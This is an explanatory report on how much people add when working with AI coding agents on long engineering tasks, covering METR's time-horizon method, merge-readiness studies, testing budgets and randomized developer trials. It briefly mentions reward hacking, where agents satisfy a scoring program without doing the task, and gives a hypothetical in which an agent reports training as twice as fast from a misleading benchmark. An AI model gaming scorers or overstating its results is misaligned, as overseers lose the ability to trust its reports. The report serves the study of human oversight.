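# What humans contribute when they work with AI on long engineering tasks

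## Attended and unattended work, and what people supply

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little or no help. They now take on tasks that would occupy a skilled programmer for hours or days, and they finish many of them alone. People who use agents for serious work still tend to stay involved by explaining what they want, checking the results and stepping in when the work goes wrong. Nobody has settled how much the final result depends on this involvement, or on which parts of it. The answer matters for deciding how closely people need to supervise agents and for estimating how fast AI research would go without people.

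### Coding agents and long tasks

A coding agent is built around a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. On its own, the model can only produce text. A second program, the harness, gives it tools to read and edit files, search the web and run commands on a computer. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *How coding agents work*, Willison's guide for programmers, summarises most of the design as a model, some standing instructions, and tools in a loop.

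*How Claude Code works*, a manual from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a user asking the agent to fix failing tests (tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as intended). The agent runs the tests, reads the error message, searches for the files involved, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

A long engineering task, such as moving a large program from one language to another or tracing a fault that appears once a week, repeats this loop many times. The request leaves much unsaid, several routes look reasonable at the start, and hours of later work can depend on an early mistake. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, for instance, count requests that would take an experienced person more than eight hours in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. An agent's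 time horizon, the length of task it completes alone at a stated success rate (usually 50%), uses the same scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that such figures describe how hard a task is. The agent itself may need far less time, or more.

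### Attended and unattended runs

An attended run is a task that an agent works on while a person can direct, correct or check it before the end. An unattended run goes from the first instruction to the final result with no human input in between. The difference is whether a person has the opportunity to step in, even if no one uses it. If an engineer starts an agent, goes to lunch and comes back to check its output before it finishes, the run is attended, whether the engineer redirects the agent or finds nothing to add. In Claude Code, the user can stop the agent with a keystroke or type a correction that the agent reads once its current tool calls finish.

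Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an unattended agent that starts every hour, looks for new bug reports and works through them. Something other than a person must then determine when the work is finished. Usually the agent checks its work against an oracle, an automatic source of right answers such as a test suite or a reference program. Anthropic's glossary treats such a check as a prerequisite for unattended runs, because without one only the agent can judge whether it has finished.

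People still do a good deal of work around an unattended run. They write the instruction and the tests beforehand, and they have to deal with the result afterward. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who repair what the agent produces, from people "on the loop", who change the instructions and checks that produced it. Comparing attended with unattended runs captures only what people add after the start, because both kinds of run include the work people did beforehand.

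An intervention is any human message or action during a run that changes what the agent does next. Refusing a step the agent proposes is an intervention, and so is answering its question if the answer changes what it does next. Wang, Yang and colleagues define this formally in *Position*. The agent follows a sequence of steps τ = (s₁, …, s_N); at some point where the work could branch, the person supplies an input u, and the agent then follows a new sequence τ′. They propose scoring agents by how closely τ′ matches the sequence the person intended. This is a good measure of whether an agent does what its user asks, but it doesn't measure whether the user asked for the right thing.

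### Five inputs in one example

In a hypothetical case, a team trains an image-recognition model, and each training run takes 30 hours. A researcher tells an agent to make the training script faster and points it to a benchmark, a short program that times one training step. In the real run, each step takes 0.7 seconds to load images from disk and then 0.3 seconds to compute. The benchmark loads one batch of images into memory and reuses it, so it measures only the computing.

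Working alone, the agent does excellent work on the wrong part of the training step. It halves the computing time to 0.15 seconds, which also halves the benchmark figure, and reports that training is now twice as fast. But a real step has only gone from 1 second to 0.85, and the run from 30 hours to 25.5. If the agent had also halved the disk wait, the run would have taken 15 hours.

*Specification* means saying what is wanted and what counts as done, including facts the agent cannot find for itself. The researcher used "faster" to mean fewer hours from launch to a model as accurate as the present one. The researcher also knows that the team will move to machines with different disks next month, which no file in the project mentions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) makes a related distinction between planning decisions (what to do, which approach to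 take, what counts as done) and execution decisions, such as which files to change. People often can't specify everything before they start. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who asked a shopping agent for toothpaste and thought to name a brand only when they saw the agent going for another one.

*Prioritization* is deciding which task to do next, which to drop and how much effort each deserves. For example, if the team will use this script only twice more, and a fault in the evaluation code is holding up three colleagues, it is best to drop the speed-up.

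A *grounding check* compares the agent's claims or results with something outside its own account. Here, somebody starts the real training job, times it for ten minutes and finds that each step takes 0.85 seconds, where the agent's report implies 0.5. A *premise check* identifies a false assumption underlying the work, in this case that a benchmark step resembles a real one. One check often leads to the other, but either can happen alone. Timing the job shows that something is wrong but not what it is. A colleague who remembers why the team wrote the benchmark can name the false assumption without running anything.

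*Research taste* is skill at judging, before the result is known, which ideas or experiments are worth pursuing. Once the disk wait is the target, the agent could fetch the next batch of images while the current one is in use, compress the images, or change the training method so the model needs fewer steps. Each idea might take a day of machine time to test properly, and someone with taste tries the good one early. Taste differs from prioritization, which depends on what the team needs, because it is closer to a forecast of what an experiment will show.

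These definitions don't require the inputs to come from people. An agent can time the real job, read the benchmark's code or ask what "faster" means. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still choose priorities, judge which ideas deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system. This doesn't show whether the results would be worse if agents did these things, which is harder to find out than who does them now.

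### What "contribute" has to mean

A person can be busy throughout a run and add nothing to its result. If "contribute" is to name something measurable, it has to mean the change in the result when one input disappears and everything else stays fixed: the task, the model, the harness, the time and the money. Write V(S) for the average quality of the result when people supply a set of inputs S. The contribution of input i is then

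V(S) − V(S without i).

The average matters because the same agent can take different paths through the same task, so a single pair of runs proves little.

Removing inputs one at a time can misstate what each contributes, as the training script shows. If either a grounding check or a premise check is enough to direct the agent to the disk wait, the team saves 15 hours per training run with both checks or with just one. Measuring quality in hours saved, the formula therefore gives each check a contribution of zero. Without either check, the saving drops to 4.5 hours, so an experimenter who tested only single removals would conclude that neither check mattered, when together they were worth 10.5 hours. The reverse error occurs when two inputs work only in combination. Removing either one then loses the whole gain, so each gets full credit for it, and the contributions add up to more than people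 supplied. A careful experiment therefore removes inputs in groups as well as individually.

Keeping everything else fixed is also hard. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, treats an agent's apparent ability as a property of the whole set-up, including how the agent searches the code, which tests it can run and how many retries it gets. The survey calls for ablations, which are experiments that remove one component and keep the rest. It also proposes measuring human effort by the number of interventions, active time, the burden of review, the type of correction, and whether people accept the work or roll it back. These measures track how much effort people put in rather than how much it helps. Forty messages from a worried user may help a project less than one sentence about a benchmark.

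### Four kinds of intervention

Some interventions were necessary for the result. In one, the researcher wrote that the benchmark never touches the disk, which the agent would not have found out. Other interventions only saved time. In one of these, the agent was about to launch the real job anyway and would have seen the problem within the hour.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) offers a practical test for telling these apart. A language model reads recorded runs and uses criteria written by human researchers to judge whether intervening at a given point would have made the agent more likely to complete the task. Making the next step tidier or more efficient does not count, and the judge must also consider whether the agent has already noticed its mistake and begun to recover. The test is limited because the judge can read how the run continued but has to guess how it would have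 gone with help. The boundary also depends on how much time is available. Saving an hour is a convenience in a week-long project, but it can determine whether there is any result when the deadline is an hour away.

A person may also step in because they have the authority or the responsibility. Somebody has to approve the purchase of new disks, or sign off before the agent's changes go into code that other teams use. Even if the agent's proposal is faultless and the approval improves nothing, the organisation keeps the step because a person answers for the outcome. *Learning When and How to Intervene* uses a single label for pauses where the agent lacks information, authorization or preferences. That is sensible for deciding when to stop an agent, but the three are better kept apart when measuring contributions, because an agent with access to more of the team's records might not need a person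 to supply the missing information, but it would still need permission to spend the team's money, however capable it became.

Some interventions make the result worse. Suppose the agent has fixed the disk wait, and the researcher sees an unfamiliar but harmless wobble in the model's error rate during training, takes it for a fault, and orders the agent to undo the change. The run goes back from 15 hours to 25.5. In a record of the session, this looks much like a rescue. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and failure reports. These categories describe what the user did, not whether it helped. A user who throws out the agent's finished work and demands a different approach may have prevented a disaster or discarded a sound solution, and someone reading the session afterwards often can't tell which.

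### The comparison that would answer the question

The cleanest design compares a person alone, an agent alone, and the two together on the same tasks with the same budget. Their average results are H, AI and HAI, respectively. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) names the possible outcomes. Human augmentation means the pair outperforms the person (HAI > H). AI augmentation means the pair outperforms the agent (HAI > AI). Synergy means the pair outperforms both (HAI > max(H, AI)).

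What people add to an agent's work is the performance of people and agent together minus that of the agent alone (HAI − AI), so a study cannot estimate it without testing the agent alone. Suppose programmers complete 40% of a set of tasks alone and 70% with an agent. They add 20 percentage points if the agent alone completes 50%, but lower the result by 10 points if it completes 80%. A study that didn't test the agent alone would report the same 40% and 70% in both cases.

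Most studies have only two of the three arms. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes from experiments in which people worked with generative AI on many kinds of tasks. All of them compare people using AI with people working alone, but only 171 also include a test of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments behind those 171 may differ from the rest in other ways too. Research on coding agents, in contrast, tends to test the agent and leave out the person, partly because, as Wang and colleagues observe, studies with human participants are expensive and do not scale.

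Researchers comparing a person alone, an agent alone and a pair need to set the budget as carefully as the arms, because the budget can change which arm does best. In a 2024 comparison, METR found that agents outperformed human experts when each had two hours, but the experts did better when each had eight. Budgets are harder to match for a pair, which uses both the person's hours and the agent's computing. If all three arms get the same amount of time, the pair has more resources than either of the others. If all three get the same money, the agent working alone can use what would have been the person's wages for more attempts. Equal time suits a team with a deadline and equal money suits a team with a fixed budget, and the two may favour different arms.

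Even a perfect three-arm study would measure only the total human contribution. Dividing that total among the five inputs would require more arms, such as one in which the agent receives a full specification but no checks. In place of such a study, we have several kinds of partial evidence. Tests of agents alone show what an agent can finish when given only an instruction. Randomized trials assign people to work with or without AI to measure uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with it. Experiments on single inputs come closest to the removal test because they supply or withhold one input and keep the agent the same. Usage logs record how often people step in during everyday work, but not what would have happened if they hadn't. Case reports follow one long project closely, often in the words of the people who ran it. Measurements inside AI companies cover the work that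 forecasts of automated research are about, but much of that data comes from the companies themselves.

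## What agents finish without human help

Tests of agents working alone provide a baseline for measuring what people add. The agent works until it stops or exhausts its budget, and then a program scores the result. In these tests, the best agents now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. This result can overstate agents' ability, because testers choose tasks that a program can score. It can also understate their ability, because testers tend to spend far less on an agent's attempt than a person's time would cost.

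### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes three seconds. One of the longer ones, a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies on past data, takes eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that is less affected by one very slow person.

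Each agent then attempts the same tasks, currently six times per task, with limits on running time and on how much text the model may produce. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, success means reaching a threshold based on human performance. METR's staff also look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and rescore those attempts.

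The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success depends on the task's length t as follows:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the curve to the agent's record. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

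This scale is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. When METR tested agents on requests from its own projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. By that ratio, 12 hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. A few facts from a maintainer could therefore make a difference of many hours on METR's scale.

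METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Before the agent starts, people have already written complete instructions and a program that scores the result. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, although *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that they improved at a similar pace on both.

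### Recent horizons and their uncertainty

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The table shows METR's estimates for four later models. The first three come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with more tasks, and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
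|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | 5.5 |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next large revision in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, and in March, after seeing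 the result for Opus 4.6, raised the guess to more than 100 hours, so the reported work week falls between the two guesses.

Measurement has become harder partly because there are fewer tasks left that agents fail. Cotra counts 19 software tasks above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks available, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

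Longer tasks are hard to add because timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a week of a professional's time, and the attempt may well fail. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks from the two collections that contain the longer work. METR therefore often estimates how long a task would take instead of measuring it. It had measured human times for five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR revised its set, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

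Two outside analysts have tested how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long the tasks take people. One of them, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with the uncertainty in those figures included. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

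Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time-horizon scale by fitting a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Within the range of 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Together, the two analyses provide much stronger support for the claim that horizons are growing fast than for any single model's estimated horizon.

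Some work is hard to measure this way at any length, because nobody can write a program to score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks in the November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, which requires something close to research taste, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Every data point on such tasks needs an expert's opinion, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish.

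### Half the time and four times in five

A 50% success rate is a poor standard for work that nobody will check. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the model's 50% horizon. The gap was smaller for the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter of their 50% horizons.

The value of an unattended run depends on how easily the team can check the result. If an agent gets a 12-hour task right half the time, a team that can easily tell good results from bad ones gains a great deal, because it can keep the good ones and redo the other tasks. Otherwise, the team has to audit everything and would do better to give the agent tasks of about an hour.

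### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error, meaning one from which it never recovers, in every minute of a task, with minutes counted on the human scale. Call the risk λ per hour. The chance of getting through a short stretch dt is then 1 − λdt, and multiplying the chances for all the stretches in a task of length t gives S(t) = e^(−λt). If the agent succeeds half the time at length T, then λ = ln 2 / T, and the formula becomes

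S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a T of 12 hours would complete half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks.

The formula also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32T. For Opus 4.6, this predicts 3 hours 52 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. METR's choice of a logistic curve is unlikely to explain the difference. If failures followed Ord's formula, a logistic fit would put the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter to a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is a tenth of its 50% horizon.

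The most likely reason for the failure is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's formula, nearly all of these tasks should have had mixed results. If each attempt has an even chance of success, six attempts at a task will all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

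A hypothetical example shows how such differences flatten the curve. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent never fails on them, whatever their length. The other half are hard, and its success on them follows Ord's formula with a half-life of 1.6 hours. At 1 hour 10 minutes, the agent completes all the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. At 12 hours, it still completes all the easy tasks but almost none of the hard ones, or about 50% overall. These results match both of Opus 4.6's horizons, which no single half-life can do.

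Fithian's finding is further evidence against a constant risk of failure. If a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one, the extra 28 minutes add almost no risk. People may take longer on a task because it involves more typing or reading, neither of which is very difficult for an agent.

The flat curve also makes the 50% horizon hard to estimate. Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a slope (β) of about 0.6. At that slope, an error of five percentage points in the success rate on 12-hour tasks moves the estimated horizon by 40%, compared with 16% under Ord's formula.

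### What a person who catches errors would add

Despite its poor fit, the constant-risk model gives a rough idea of what checks during a run could be worth. Suppose a person follows the agent's work and catches and repairs a share c of its fatal errors. The rate of errors that get through falls from λ to (1 − c)λ, and the horizon grows from T to

T / (1 − c)

Catching half the errors doubles the horizon, and catching nine in ten multiplies it by ten. These figures are illustrative, since the fraction of errors caught in real projects, c, is unknown.

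The rule holds even if some tasks are harder than others. If each task has its own half-life and the person catches the same share of errors on all of them, every half-life grows by the same factor, and so do the 50% and 80% horizons. The gain in success rate, however, depends on how steeply success falls with task length. If all tasks had the same half-life, catching half the errors would raise success on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 71%. On the flatter curve that METR measured for Opus 4.6, the same doubling of the horizon would raise it only to 60%.

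The calculation assumes that the risk is constant within each task and that the person spots an error before later work depends on it. It also assumes that the repair is complete, uses none of the budget, and never undoes correct work. The least plausible assumption is that c is the same for every task. In the example of the slow training script, someone who remembers that the benchmark never touches the disk catches the fatal error at once, while a better programmer who lacks that memory could watch for hours without catching it.

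The errors also change as models improve. For the 2025 paper, METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of the GPT-4 failures, the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work, which a bystander could have pointed out. Only two of the o1 failures were of this kind, but 16 came from giving up too early, compared with eight of the GPT-4 failures.

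Improvement of this sort can reduce what the person adds without making the pair any worse. Suppose a person catches nine of every ten fatal errors the agent makes, so the pair's horizon is ten times the agent's. A new model then avoids eight of those nine, which makes its own horizon five times the old one. The person catches one of the two remaining errors, so the pair's horizon is unchanged. The person's help now doubles the agent's horizon instead of multiplying it by ten.

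### What automatic tests miss

An agent's code can pass every test and still need more work from someone else. METR studied this in *Research Update* (August 2025) by giving an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real requests from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had already done the same work, taking 20 minutes to four hours per request (1.3 hours on average), and had written tests for it. METR ran those tests on the agent's changes without letting the agent see them. Its researchers then read one attempt per request, excluding any in which the agent had found the human solution online, and judged whether each change could be merged into the project's code as it stood.

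The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points. None of the 15 changes the researchers read was ready to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of defect.

| Defect | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
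| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of the five defects. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole request. The researchers describe these estimates as rough, and they had not written the original code. The requests came from METR's early-2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, perhaps partly because of the time spent on repairs.

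Fixing most of these defects does not require deep expertise. METR notes that a reminder might be enough to fix missing documentation, and both projects publish their standards. A reviewer who sent the work back once with a short list of defects might have saved much of the 26 minutes. METR also used a basic harness and gave the agent a single attempt to meet every standard, on mature projects with stricter rules than most code has to satisfy.

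The study also has no human comparison group, and maintainers reject people's work too. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher Joel Becker, writing as joelbkr, mentions a later METR study of agents' changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks. METR first thought of saying in the title that "most" of those changes would not be merged, but changed the word to "many" after accounting for how often maintainers reject changes written by people.

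Agents have improved a great deal since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades changes by whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in its comparison. This result can't be compared directly with the zero in METR's study, because the tasks and graders differ. But a score near 50% means maintainers would still have to fix or reject many of the changes.

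Results are similar for other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, even though the six included the top two models on its own index of AI capabilities.

Paid freelance projects were even harder for the agents of 2025. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published that October, tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed, and reviewers judge whether a client would accept the agent's version. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Much of the work was design, animation or architecture, so the result is weaker evidence about software than about the range of work people pay for. The agents tested are also now more than a year old.

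According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's index, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

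Another difficulty with comparing 80% horizons, which Naam discusses as an objection, is that some everyday requests may be impossible as stated. If more than a fifth are impossible at every task length, even a perfect agent would never reach 80% success, so it would have no 80% horizon. Part of the gap could therefore reflect poor requests, which a person could fix by changing the specification.

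### Whether agents get enough budget

Becker argues that many tests understate what agents can do because the testers spend too little on them. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on seven open-ended research problems in machine learning. With two hours per problem, the agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high.

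The 2024 agents' scores kept rising as METR's researchers gave them more attempts, though the experts gained more from each additional hour. Becker recalls that the researchers had expected the agents' scores to level off soon.

Becker finds the same problem in other tests. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. Each task in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model, but several models stop after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tend to score higher. A person could help on PostTrainBench just by telling the agent to continue, but adding a line to the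 harness could do the same.

On RE-Bench, a single long attempt eventually levels off. A larger budget improves results by letting the agent make many shorter attempts and keep the one with the highest score. This works because RE-Bench provides an oracle, a score the agent can see as it works. Without an oracle, someone has to choose the best attempt, and if the agent picks at random, ten attempts do no better on average than one. A larger budget can therefore replace a person who would have repaired the work, but without an oracle it increases the need for a person, or a very good automatic reviewer, to choose among the results.

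Repeated attempts also help only on tasks that the agent sometimes gets right, which limits how far they can raise its success rate. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and sometimes solved another third, so an oracle and unlimited attempts would raise its success rate on them from about half to two thirds. Of the 19 long software tasks, Opus 4.6 reliably solved four, sometimes solved ten and never solved five, so an oracle and unlimited attempts would bring it to 14 of 19, or 74%. It might solve some of the remaining five with longer attempts, but others may need a fact or an idea that more attempts would not supply.

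Becker writes that METR doesn't know when additional spending stops helping. More spending seems most useful for experiments that benefit from many cheap tries and for large software projects that divide into parts. Cotra expects such divisible projects to become more common as tasks get longer. People can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but they can usually split a month of work into pieces and do several at once. If agents can reliably complete 80-hour pieces, other agents might assign the pieces and keep the records, which would make projects of almost any size feasible. By early 2026, agents working from very exact specifications had already written a compiler and a web browser, work that would have taken a person weeks or months.

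Cotra doubts that every project can be divided into separate tasks, because people on a team rely on an understanding of the whole that they never fully write down. Dividing a six-month project into tasks that can be done without that understanding might itself take two months. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so someone has already done that work before the agent starts.

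## Randomized trials of people working with AI

Most randomized trials of AI in software work compare people who are allowed to use AI with people who are not, so they measure what the AI adds to the person (HAI − H), not what the person adds to the AI (HAI − AI). They are still relevant to what people contribute, because whether the AI helps or hinders often depends on knowledge that the person has and the AI lacks.

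### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial. The researchers recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it, and the project contained 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs and features they planned to work on, split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

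Defining the tasks before the coin flip guards against a weakness of earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise both counts without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues instead measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI) / (average time without AI) − 1

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without. They took 19% longer when AI was available (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts.

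Both the developers and outside experts expected AI to save time. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers' average forecast corresponds to 46 minutes with it, their estimate after the trial to 48, and the measured result to 71. The outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting 39% less time and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38% less. The developers were good at telling long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 both with and without AI. They misjudged the effect of AI specifically, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which staff estimate their own speedup. People who can't tell whether an agent made them faster may also misjudge which of their own interventions helped.

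### What the developers knew and the AI did not

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it didn't help. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The projects were large and complex. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. Developers also reported that the AI failed to use important unwritten knowledge about the project.

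In 84 hours of labelled screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and they were idle somewhat more often. They also spent time writing prompts. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took 9% of their time, and waiting for its output took only 4%.

A developer with five years on a project can often see the fix as soon as the bug report arrives. Explaining the fix to an agent, along with the conventions it has to respect, may take as long as typing it. AI had already saved time on work that requires no such knowledge. Becker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which programmers using AI wrote a very simple web server 56% faster. This contrast supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the 2023 experiment differs from theirs in many other ways. Becker and colleagues also call their analysis of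 causes speculative, since they had too few tasks to test each cause properly.

The trial had no arm in which AI worked alone, but METR later tested an agent by itself on 18 of the trial's requests, and none of its changes were ready to merge. People finished such tasks to the projects' standards, though they took longer with AI. On these tasks, then, AI didn't save people time, and people were needed to finish the work. The comparison is rough because the agent had only one attempt.

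### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The table gives the estimates METR (2026) published in February. Negative numbers mean that developers took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
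|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025: 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect. METR puts little weight on either result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who did take part often withheld the tasks on which they most wanted its help, and between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had done this. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

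Which tasks developers submit can greatly change a trial's estimate. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial will show no effect. Across all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to turn down an experiment that might require working without AI. Some developers who stayed didn't finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of them.

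Task time had also become harder to measure. By late 2025, many developers started an agent on one task and did something else while it ran. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for 50 minutes, and works on another bug in the meantime, it isn't clear whether the first task took ten minutes or an hour. Time is even harder to assign to tasks when a developer runs several agents at once.

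METR believes that AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimates of the speedup are probably lower bounds. The refusals alone don't establish this, because they show only that developers expected AI to help or enjoyed using it. Developers in the first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

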